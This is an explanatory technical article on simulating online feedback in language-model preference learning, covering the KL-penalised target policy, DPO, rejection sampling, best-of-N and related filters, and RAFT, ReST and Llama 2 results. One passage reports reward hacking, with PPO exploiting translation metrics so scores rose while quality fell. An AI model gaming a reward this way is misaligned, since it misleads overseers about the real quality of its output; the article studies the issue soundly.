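# Simulating online feedback in preference learning by sampling and filtering a model's outputs

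## What is online feedback, and what replaces it in offline training?

Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons between answers instead of on examples of correct ones. Developers use it when quality is easier to recognise than to specify. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither is the right answer, but a reader can still prefer one.

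In online training, the model writes new answers during the run and receives judgements on them, whereas offline training uses answers and judgements collected before the run begins. Lambert reports that online methods perform slightly better in published comparisons but need far more infrastructure. Sampling and filtering provides some of the same benefit with less infrastructure. The model writes many candidate answers in advance, a learned judge scores them, and the developer keeps some and trains on them as a fixed dataset.

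### Policies, judges and preference pairs

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a user who asks which places to visit in Paris. One possible answer recommends Notre-Dame and describes its history. Another advises the user to avoid Paris and visit the French countryside. A third might just list monuments.

A language model can produce all three. It gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. This makes the model a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here, the actions are responses to a prompt. Every training update changes this policy, while the reference policy stays fixed. The reference policy is usually a copy of the model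 after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

The judge is whatever supplies the preference signal. A person who reads the first two Paris answers will probably favour the one about Notre-Dame. That answer becomes the chosen response and the countryside answer the rejected one, and together they form a preference pair. The judge can also be another language model or an automatic checker, such as a set of tests for computer code. The most common substitute for a person is a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and one response and outputs a single number. Developers usually build it by adding a small scoring layer to a language model, then train it on human comparisons.

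Human raters need a substitute because training uses up answers quickly. Guo and colleagues found that a model's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 training steps, which took roughly 256,000 samples. Expert judgement is even scarcer. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) treats the result of training directly on an expert's scores as the best attainable, but considers such training impractical and uses a cheaper reward model instead. Even the expert in that experiment was a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.5.

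### From comparisons to a target policy

Turning comparisons into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}},$$

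where $\Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ is the gap between the two rewards and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only the gap counts: adding ten to every score for a prompt changes no prediction. To train the reward model, developers minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the human-labelled pairs, with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. This pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one.

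Maximising the score alone would be a mistake. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, a reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and a policy with no restraint can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

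The left-hand term is the average reward of the responses that the policy $\pi$ writes. The KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average, over responses from $\pi$, of the log of the ratio of their probability under $\pi$ to their probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

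This problem has an exact solution, the target policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, then uses $Z(x)$ to rescale the results so that they sum to one.

The proof starts by dividing the objective by $-\beta$, so that the problem becomes minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Moving the reward inside the logarithm puts $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ in the denominator, and dividing that by $Z(x)$ makes it a probability distribution. The objective is then the KL divergence between $\pi$ and this distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions are identical, so the best $\pi$ is the distribution in the formula.

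Suppose that, for the Paris question, the reference policy writes the bare list (reward 1) 50% of the time, the countryside advice (reward 0) 30% of the time and the Notre-Dame answer (reward 2) 20% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the target policy writes the list 43% of the time, the countryside advice 10% and the Notre-Dame answer 47%. Halving $\beta$ raises the Notre-Dame answer to 73%. Because the formula only reweights the reference policy's probabilities, a response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability, however high its reward.

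$Z(x)$ is easy to compute when there are only three possible answers, but with real text it is a sum over every response the model could write, which nobody can compute. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers instead approach the target distribution by trial and error. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Li, Jelassi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Q-Probe* that selecting among already-written responses can approach the same distribution as the number of candidates goes to infinity.

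Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes a different route. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the target formula to express the reward in terms of the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)) + \beta \log Z(x)$. A Bradley-Terry comparison subtracts one reward from another for the same prompt, so the intractable $Z(x)$ term cancels. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ gives a loss that developers can compute directly from preference pairs:

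$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho_\theta(y_c) - \log \rho_\theta(y_r)]\big)\Big],$$

where $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the probability of a response under $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This ratio records how much likelier the response has become since training began. The loss falls when that ratio grows more for the chosen response than for the rejected one, and the update is strongest on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

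DPO still needs preference pairs. In the original recipe, the reference policy generates both responses and people label which one they prefer. But Rafailov and colleagues expected that developers would rather reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from other models. For that case, they proposed first fine-tuning the reference policy on the chosen responses, which reduces the mismatch between the policy and the data but does not remove it.

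### Fresh samples and fresh judgements

Training is on-policy when the current policy wrote the responses and off-policy when they came from any other source, including an earlier version of the same model. Guo and colleagues distinguish two gaps between the data and the policy in off-policy training. One exists from the start if a different model wrote the data, and the other grows as training moves the policy away from its starting point. They checked for the initial gap by having an old model, GPT-2 Large, assign probabilities to summaries. It gave much lower probability to summaries from PaLM 2 S than to its own.

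The word "online" can refer to where the responses come from or to who judges them and when, which are separate matters. Guo and colleagues call training online if the current policy writes the responses and a judge, human or not, rates them immediately. By that definition, the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF is always online, even if the reward model learned from comparisons that people made months earlier. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) calls much the same procedure "offline RLHF". In that procedure, all the human choices are collected on the starting model's responses, and a reward model is fitted to them and frozen. The policy then writes and learns from new responses throughout the run. The paper reserves "online" for training in which new choices on new responses keep updating the reward model too.

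Theoretical work mostly follows the stricter usage. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), offline RLHF learns from a fixed log of the starting policy's responses, whereas online RLHF gets a new label on the current policy's responses in every round and refits the reward to all the labels so far. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) also distinguish the online case by the collection of additional preference data.

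It is clearer to drop the single label and ask about samples and judgements separately. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, divides the making of training data along the same line, with one stage for producing responses and another for evaluating them. The main combinations are these:

| Combination | Source of the responses | Source of the judgements | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
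| Fixed human-labelled pairs | The reference policy or other models, before training | People, before training | DPO on a public dataset |
| Old samples, learned judge | The reference policy or an earlier version of the policy | A reward model or another language model | Sampling and filtering |
| Fresh samples, learned judge | The current policy, during training | A frozen reward model or another language model | Standard RLHF |
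| Fresh samples, fresh human labels | The current policy, during training | People, during training | Online RLHF as Asghari and colleagues define it |

Standard RLHF with a frozen reward model samples new text from the policy during training but collects no new preference judgements. The reward model scores each sample by extrapolating from comparisons of older text, and it must extrapolate further as the policy changes. Using a general-purpose language model as the judge removes the dependence on one old set of comparisons, but the judgements still don't come from the people whose preferences matter.

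Even researchers rarely collect fresh human labels. Asghari and colleagues, for example, simulated human choices with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy they were training. In that simulation, their full online method, which also seeks out informative comparisons, matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 choices while using fewer than 20,000.

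Freshness is also a matter of degree. The same experiments include a "periodic" version, which gathers 400 batches of 64 choices with one version of the policy, retrains the reward model and the policy, then gathers the next 400 batches with the new version. Semi-online training applies the same idea to the samples by updating the model that generates them only after a set number of steps.

### Where sampling and filtering fits

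The simplest form of sampling and filtering uses a reward model to score answers generated before training. For the Paris question, the starting model might generate sixteen answers for the reward model to score. The developer can then keep the highest-scoring answer as an example to imitate, or pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one for DPO. This requires no new human labels, and the policy generates no answers while it trains. Repeating the cycle with the improved policy produces more up-to-date samples.

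Guo and colleagues classify one sample-and-filter method, statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO), as using both on-policy generation and online feedback. RSO does not strictly meet their own definition, which requires responses from the policy at the current step, because it draws its candidates from the starting model before preference training begins. The classification still has some basis, since RSO filters those candidates so that the remaining ones resemble responses from the target policy. It skips the many intermediate policies that an online run passes through and tries to estimate the target policy directly.

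Offline training is attractive mainly because it takes less compute. In an online run, the policy must keep writing new responses and the reward model must keep scoring them, and both take more compute as the networks grow. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) separated generation from training. Their policy wrote a large batch of translations, a reward model scored them, and the researchers then fine-tuned the policy on that batch several times, raising the minimum score for inclusion each time.

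Training on filtered data is also simpler than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has to estimate its gradients from samples, and usually needs an additional network, the value function, to make those estimates less noisy. Filtered data needs only a supervised loss, computed on a fixed file of text. If the loss is DPO, a developer can also run the reference policy over the file once and store its probabilities instead of keeping that model in memory. According to Lambert, this halves peak memory use.

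Because generation finishes before training starts, a developer can also read the responses that passed the filter and remove any that show reward hacking, meaning they earn high scores by exploiting flaws in the judge. Gulcehre and colleagues found that in online training, PPO quickly learned to exploit weaknesses in two automatic translation metrics, BLEU and BLEURT, and could raise its scores while the translations got worse. Reading the data first catches only the flaws a reader notices, and a filter that keeps the highest-scoring responses will also tend to keep the ones the judge has most overrated.

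## What distribution do sampled and filtered outputs follow?

Filtering responses sampled from the reference policy changes how often each response appears in the training data, because some responses pass the filter more often than others. One acceptance rule makes the filtered responses follow the target policy exactly, but developers rarely use it in its pure form because it discards too many candidates. They use simpler filters, such as keeping the best of several responses, which produce a distribution that resembles the target policy but differs from it in predictable ways.

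### Rejection sampling

The exact rule is a case of rejection sampling, a method that John von Neumann published in 1951 for turning samples from one distribution into samples from another. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, used it to build the training data for RSO. The procedure draws a response $y$ from the reference policy and accepts it with probability

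$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}(x)$ is the highest reward that any response to the prompt can earn. The top response always passes. For every $\beta$ points that a response falls below the top, its chance of passing shrinks by a factor of $e$, about 2.7.

The proof takes one line. Multiplying the chance of drawing a response by the chance of accepting it gives

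$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - r_{\max}(x))/\beta} = e^{-r_{\max}(x)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The factor $e^{-r_{\max}(x)/\beta}$ is the same for every response, so it does not affect their relative proportions. The remaining expression is the numerator of the target policy. Discarding the rejected responses rescales the proportions to sum to one, so the filter samples from the target policy without computing $Z(x)$.

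Adding up the same expression over all responses gives the acceptance rate, the fraction of candidates that pass:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{(r(x,y) - r_{\max}(x))/\beta}\right] = \frac{Z(x)}{e^{\,r_{\max}(x)/\beta}}.$$

Suppose that a prompt has only four possible responses, A to D, and that $\beta = 1$:

| Response | Reward | Probability under the reference policy | Chance of passing | Product of the two | Share of accepted responses |
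|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.085 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.135 | 0.041 | 0.173 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.368 | 0.074 | 0.314 |
| D | 3 | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.427 |

The products add up to an acceptance rate of 0.234. The mean reward rises from 1.0 to 2.08, at a KL divergence of 0.54 from the reference policy. Response A, the worst of the four, still makes up 8.5% of accepted responses, because removing it altogether would raise the KL divergence by more than it would raise the mean reward.

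Lowering $\beta$ makes the filter stricter. At $\beta = 0.5$, the acceptance rate falls to 13%, and D makes up 75% of the accepted responses. As $\beta$ approaches zero, only D passes, and the acceptance rate levels off at 10%, the probability of drawing D. The rate stays this high only because the example has so few possible responses. A language model can give vastly more responses to a real prompt, and the highest-scoring one may have almost no chance of being sampled. A response three points below the maximum passes 5% of the time at $\beta = 1$ but about once in ten trillion tries at $\beta = 0.1$. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) notes that $\beta$ is often small in practice, so developers turn to methods that always accept a fixed fraction of the candidates.

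### Best-of-N

The most common of these methods is best-of-N, which draws $N$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, so every prompt yields a response after a fixed number of samples. Many papers, including the Llama 2 paper, also call this "rejection sampling", although it has no random acceptance step. Liu and colleagues showed that the exact rule becomes best-of-N when the highest score among the candidates stands in for $r_{\max}$ and $\beta$ goes to zero, because it then accepts only the top candidate.

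Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, wrote down the distribution that results. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same score, then

$$\pi_N(y \mid x) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N.$$

The term $F(y)^N$ is the chance that none of the $N$ draws ranks above $y$. Subtracting $F^-(y)^N$ removes the cases in which $y$ was never drawn. For best-of-4 in the example, the probabilities are $1 - 0.9^4 = 0.344$ for D, $0.9^4 - 0.7^4 = 0.416$ for C, 0.215 for B and 0.026 for A.

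The mean reward for best-of-4 is again 2.08, but the mixture of outputs is different. Best-of-4 almost eliminates A, but it returns D less often than the target policy does. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the target policy. Subtracting the KL divergence from the mean reward leaves 1.49 for best-of-4 and 1.55 for the target policy. With $\beta = 1$, that difference of 0.06 is also the KL divergence of best-of-4 from the target policy. The two distributions are close here, but a developer who looked only at the mean reward would miss the difference.

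The best-of-N distribution differs from the target policy because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. If D's reward were 30 instead of 3, best-of-4 would produce the same mixture of outputs, but the target policy would produce D almost every time.

A well-known formula gives the KL divergence of best-of-N when every individual response is very unlikely. Let $u$ be the fraction of the reference policy's output that scores below a given response. For a single random draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$ draws it has density $N u^{N-1}$. The KL divergence between these distributions is $\log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$, and the average of $\log u$ for the best draw is $-1/N$, which gives

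$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Beirami and colleagues proved that this value, which many papers quoted as exact, is only an upper bound. A response with appreciable probability covers an interval of $u$ instead of a single point, and merging outcomes like this can lower a KL divergence but never raise it. In the example, the bound for best-of-4 is 0.64 and the true value is 0.59.

The gap between the formula and the true KL divergence can be much larger. With two equally likely responses, the true value never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as $N$ increases. In the four-response example, best-of-100 returns D almost every time and has a KL divergence of 2.30, while the formula gives 3.62. The formula is accurate when $N^2$ times the probability of the most likely response is far below one. It fails once $N$ times the probability of the highest-scoring response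 is far above one, because extra draws then rarely change which response is selected.

The formula tends to be accurate for long, open-ended answers but not for short factual ones. In tests with Gemma 9B, a Google model from 2024, Beirami and colleagues found that it gave too high a value at about 20 samples for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" Studies that plotted reward against this formula therefore made best-of-N appear, if anything, to diverge more from the original model than it did.

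The same paper shows that the win rate, the chance that the judge prefers a best-of-N response to an ordinary one from the reference policy, is at most $N/(N+1)$. This is because the comparison involves $N+1$ draws, and the best-of-N response is chosen from $N$ of them. In the example, best-of-4 wins 78% of the time, counting ties as half, against a limit of 80%.

### Thresholds, top-K and reshaped rewards

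A score threshold keeps drawing until a response reaches a fixed score. It sets the probability of everything below the threshold to zero and leaves the proportions among the remaining responses as they were. If a fraction $w$ of the reference policy's output passes, the KL divergence is $\log(1/w)$ and each kept response takes $1/w$ draws on average. A top-K filter draws a batch of $M$ candidates and keeps the $K$ best. Applied to the four responses, these filters give the following mixtures:

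| Filter | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL divergence | Draws per kept response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, $\beta = 1$ (target policy) | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 | 2.08 | 0.54 | 4.3 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.026 | 0.215 | 0.416 | 0.344 | 2.08 | 0.59 | 4 |
| Top 2 of 4 | 0.102 | 0.344 | 0.356 | 0.198 | 1.65 | 0.25 | 2 |
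| Score of at least 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 1.67 | 0.51 | 1.7 |
| Score of at least 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 2.33 | 1.20 | 3.3 |

Keeping the top two of four samples gives almost the same mean reward as requiring a score of at least 1, but the threshold moves the distribution about twice as far from the reference policy. That divergence comes from removing A completely, and the threshold then treats B and D alike. Beirami and colleagues likewise found that best-of-N gets a higher win rate than a threshold at the same KL divergence. Thresholds have an advantage in compute, since requiring a score of at least 2 gives a higher mean reward than best-of-4 with fewer draws.

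Anil and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, covered all of these filters with one result. Their framework, GRAFT (generalised rejection sampling fine-tuning), allows any rule whose chance of accepting a response rises with its score and with its rank in the batch. Let $a(y)$ be the average chance that $y$ passes once the reference policy has written it. The accepted responses then follow $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,a(y)$, rescaled to sum to one. Since $a(y) = \exp(\log a(y))$, this is the target-policy formula with a different reward in it:

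$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log a(y).$$

Every such filter therefore solves the KL-penalised objective exactly, but for the reshaped reward $\hat r$ rather than the judge's reward. The paper is about diffusion models, which mostly generate images, but the argument does not depend on the kind of model that produces the samples.

Any reweighting of the reference policy is optimal for some reward, so this result is weaker than it sounds. It is useful because it shows which reward a given filter maximises. A threshold gives the same reward to everything that passes and minus infinity to everything else. When scores vary continuously, best-of-N has the reshaped reward $\beta (N-1)\log F(y)$. In the four-response example, best-of-4 acts like the exact rule with rewards of 0, 2.4, 3.5 and 4.0 in place of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The step from A to B is then worth 2.4 points and the step from C to D only half a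 point, so best-of-4 almost removes A but promotes D less than the target policy does.

Acceptance rules can also depend on the other outputs in the batch. For a task with a pass/fail checker, Anil and colleagues kept one copy of each distinct output that passed. This makes the reshaped reward higher for rarer outputs, so removing duplicates acts as a diversity bonus.

### How close best-of-N comes to the target policy

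The reshaped reward also shows when best-of-N would match the target policy perfectly. The quantity $(N-1)\log F$ has to equal $(r - r_{\max})/\beta$, so the scores of the reference policy's responses must satisfy

$$F(r) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r - r_{\max}}{\beta\,(N-1)}\right).$$

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient when all scores are distinct. To meet it, scores must be most common just below the maximum and exponentially rarer further down. In the four-response example, the best response is instead the rarest. A finite list of responses can come close to meeting the condition but never meet it exactly. For example, the paper shows that with $d$ equally likely responses and suitable rewards, the KL divergence shrinks in proportion to $1/d^2$.

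Other results explain why best-of-N does well even when the match is imperfect. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that if a method stays within the KL limit and its mean reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, its KL divergence from the target policy is at most $\varepsilon/\beta$. A method with nearly the best reward must therefore have an output distribution close to the target policy. They also showed that best-of-N approaches the optimum as responses get longer, if tokens are independent and the reward is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended this to models in which each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones.

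We can infer little about ordinary sample sizes from these limits, because the number of candidates has to grow exponentially with the length of the response. At a KL divergence of 0.1 per token, a 100-token answer needs about 22,000 candidates. The 2026 result also concerns the divergence per token, so the total divergence over the whole response need not vanish. And a reward model that scores an answer as a whole may not split into a sum of local scores.

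With $\beta$ fixed, raising $N$ does not make best-of-N settle on the target policy. In the example it moves past the target policy and ends up returning D every time. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a variant that does converge. It draws $N$ candidates and picks one at random, with weights proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. It needs no value for $r_{\max}$ and never rejects a whole batch. For rewards between 0 and 1, its distance from the target policy, measured as a KL divergence, is at most

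$$\frac{1}{N}\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\beta}\right).$$

This is about $0.27/N$ at $\beta = 1$, so a few samples are enough, but about $5{,}500/N$ at $\beta = 0.1$. Random selection avoids the collapsing acceptance rate but still needs a very large number of samples when $\beta$ is small.

### How many samples it takes

A rule that chooses among a fixed number $N$ of draws can return D only if D is among them, which happens with probability $1 - 0.9^N$. The target policy returns D 43% of the time, so no such rule can reproduce it with fewer than six draws. Rejection sampling can average 4.3 draws because it sometimes takes many more than six. If it is limited to a fixed batch, it accepts nothing 34% of the time with four draws and 1.4% of the time with sixteen.

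In general, this limit depends on the largest ratio between a response's probability under the target policy and its probability under the reference policy. In the example, that is $0.427/0.1 = 4.27$ for response D, which is one divided by the acceptance rate. In *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, Block and Polyanskiy (2023) studied how many draws are enough if the output distribution may differ slightly from the target. They measured the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. For an error of $\varepsilon$, about $\exp(\mathrm{KL}/\varepsilon)$ draws are enough, where KL is the divergence of the target from the source distribution. They also proved that no selection rule, however clever, needs far fewer draws in the worst case.

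For the KL-penalised target policy, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put the cost of rejection sampling at about $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$ samples, where rewards run from zero to $R_{\max}$. This is a worst case, in which almost everything the reference policy writes scores near the bottom. They proposed replacing the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared change in each response's relative probability. The new target policy multiplies the reference probability by a number that grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially:

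$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda(x)}{\beta},\, 0\right),$$

where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example with $\beta = 1$, $\lambda$ is zero and the four probabilities become 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The mean reward is 2.0, slightly lower than before, and one candidate in three passes instead of fewer than one in four. The difference is dramatic at small $\beta$. For a reward range of 3 and $\beta = 0.1$, the chi-squared version needs on the order of 30 samples, up to logarithmic factors, while the worst case for the KL version is about ten trillion.

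A developer who wants only a high reward, not the exact mixture, needs fewer samples. Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with an arbitrary better policy. They measured coverage by the ratio of that policy's probabilities to the reference policy's, averaged over the better policy's responses. If the judge is accurate, the shortfall in reward is roughly proportional to this average divided by $N$. For the target policy in the example, the average ratio is 2.4 and the largest is 4.3. With real text, the average can be exponentially smaller than the largest ratio, which helps explain why best-of-N works with modest batches even where sampling exactly from the target policy would be impractical. If the judge makes errors, larger batches eventually make the results worse.

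*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relates coverage to the batch size $N$ through the fraction of a good policy's responses that the policy writes at least $N$ times as often as the model producing the candidates does. On pass-or-fail tasks, this fraction determines the shortfall of best-of-N, up to constant factors. For the target policy in the example, the fraction is 43% at $N = 4$, because of D, and zero at $N = 5$.

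They also trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that coverage could get worse during training even as the KL divergence from the data kept improving. The checkpoint with the lowest loss is therefore not always the best one to sample candidates from.

### The unknown maximum and the missing responses

Rejection sampling needs $r_{\max}$, which nobody knows for real text. An estimate that is too high only slows sampling. If a developer assumed a maximum of 5 in the four-response example, the accepted responses would still follow the target policy, but the acceptance rate would drop from 23% to 3.2%.

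Underestimating the maximum changes the distribution. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski et al., 2021) analyzes a sampler that accepts every response whose calculated chance of passing exceeds one. With an assumed maximum of 2 in the example, D should pass $e$ times as often as C, but C already passes every time, so the two pass equally often. D's share of the accepted responses falls from 43% to 22%, and the mean reward falls from 2.08 to 1.74. The total variation distance from the target policy is at most the target policy's probability of the responses above the assumed maximum. Here that limit is 0.43 and the actual distance is 0.21.

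The error can be tiny if responses above the assumed maximum ratio are rare. Eikema and colleagues sampled from a Poisson distribution with mean 11 by filtering draws from one with mean 10. The ratio between the two distributions' probabilities has no finite maximum, yet they reached an error below 0.0001 while accepting a quarter of the draws.

Liu and colleagues estimated $r_{\max}$ as the highest score among 64 candidates for each prompt. A sample maximum can't exceed the true maximum, so any error is an underestimate, which is the harmful direction. The estimate also makes the filter relative, because the best of 64 candidates has a calculated acceptance probability of one even if all of them are poor. Their algorithm then removes the responses it has accepted, recalculates the maximum and continues until it has enough distinct responses. The proof that these follow the target policy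 holds only as the number of candidates goes to infinity. Even then, requiring distinct responses changes the distribution if there are few possible responses. In the example, collecting four distinct responses would return A, B, C and D once each, whatever their rewards.

A filter cannot return a response that the sampler did not produce, however high that response's reward would be. A language model rarely gives any text a probability of exactly zero, but a response with a probability of one in a million has only about a 1 in 16,000 chance of appearing among 64 candidates.

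Sampling settings can make unlikely responses impossible. Liu and colleagues drew candidates at a temperature of 0.7, which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and allowed only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so a response that needed any other token could not occur. The filter therefore reweights a narrower distribution than the reference policy in the formula. Eikema and colleagues showed that when responses are missing in this way, the error is never lower than their total probability under the target, however many candidates the sampler draws.

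A developer can get around this only by changing the sampler. Eikema and colleagues wanted texts containing the word "Wikileaks" from GPT-2, a 2019 model, so they tried sampling candidates with prompts that already mentioned it. The target distribution stayed the same, and the acceptance rule corrected for the difference between the prompted and unprompted model.

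## How are filtered outputs used as fine-tuning targets?

The simplest way to use filtered outputs is to treat them as example answers and fine-tune the model on them with the ordinary next-token loss,

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which makes each token of a kept response more likely given the tokens before it. The scores decide which responses enter the file and then play no further part in training.

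This loss is smallest when the policy reproduces the distribution of responses in the file. In the four-response example, a model that perfectly fits the best-of-4 winners has a mean reward of 2.08, and more passes over the same file cannot raise it. To raise it further, the developer has to sample again from the improved model. The best of four winners is the best of sixteen original draws, so a second round would bring the mean reward to 2.81. The loop has no KL penalty, so with enough rounds the model would return response D every time.

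### RAFT, ReST and Llama 2

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, built this loop in its plainest form, which they called reward-ranked fine-tuning. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw 2,048 prompts and sample $K$ responses to each from the current model.
2. Score the responses with a reward model and keep the best one for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the current model on the winners for two epochs, then start the next round with the new model.

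The RAFT experiments started from a version of LLaMA-7B, a 2023 Meta model, that the researchers had fine-tuned on the preferred responses in a public dataset of conversations. RAFT with $K = 32$ raised the mean reward on unseen prompts from 0.77 to 2.29. PPO reached 2.08 with one KL penalty and 2.16 with a weaker one. In a blind comparison with the weaker-penalty PPO model on 100 prompts, human raters preferred RAFT 44 times and PPO 32 times, and called the rest ties. The comparison slightly favours RAFT, because memory limits forced the researchers to train only a small set of added weights with PPO, while RAFT updated the whole model.

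Fine-tuning on the best samples also yielded much lower reward than selecting the best sample directly. Best-of-8 sampling from the starting model at a temperature of 0.85 had a mean reward of 2.91. After many rounds of training on samples selected this way, the model reached only 2.18 with a single sample. The four-response example is therefore optimistic in assuming a perfect fit.

Developers can add a KL penalty to RAFT by subtracting $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each score before ranking. In a run with $K = 8$, setting $\beta = 0.1$ kept the model closer to its starting point and lowered the final reward from 2.14 to 2.03.

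ReST, the translation method of Gulcehre and colleagues, reuses each batch of samples for several rounds of fine-tuning. A Grow step samples the batch and adds it to the original human translations. The Improve steps that follow fine-tune on the data that passes a score threshold, which rises through values such as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Successive steps have less data to train on, so the researchers lowered the learning rate each time to limit overfitting.

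For German-to-English translation, they sampled 100 candidates per sentence, or 16 million in total for each Grow step. On a scale of 0 to 100, the mean reward changed as follows:

| Training | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps after the second | 83.1 |
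| Online PPO | 71.6 |

Almost all of the gain came from filtering, since training on the unfiltered samples added only one point. But these scores come from the same reward model used for filtering. Human raters preferred every ReST variant to the supervised model, though their ranking of the variants differed from the reward model's. One Grow step was best by human ratings, even though further Grow steps kept raising the reward.

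ReST's fixed threshold can leave a difficult sentence with no training data, whereas RAFT keeps one response per prompt, even if it is poor. Gulcehre and colleagues also tried a separate threshold for each sentence, based on the percentiles of its candidates' scores, and got similar results.

Meta used best-of-$K$ fine-tuning on a larger scale for its 2023 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company trained five successive versions, each with newer human comparisons and a better reward model. Up to the fourth version, it used only best-of-$K$ fine-tuning, and after that it applied PPO on top of the fine-tuned model. Only the largest model (70 billion parameters) generated samples, and the smaller models trained on its best ones. Dong and colleagues had also found that a stronger sampler helps. GPT-Neo-2.7B reached a reward of 0.74 when it trained on LLaMA-7B's best samples, but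 only 0.21 when it trained on its own.

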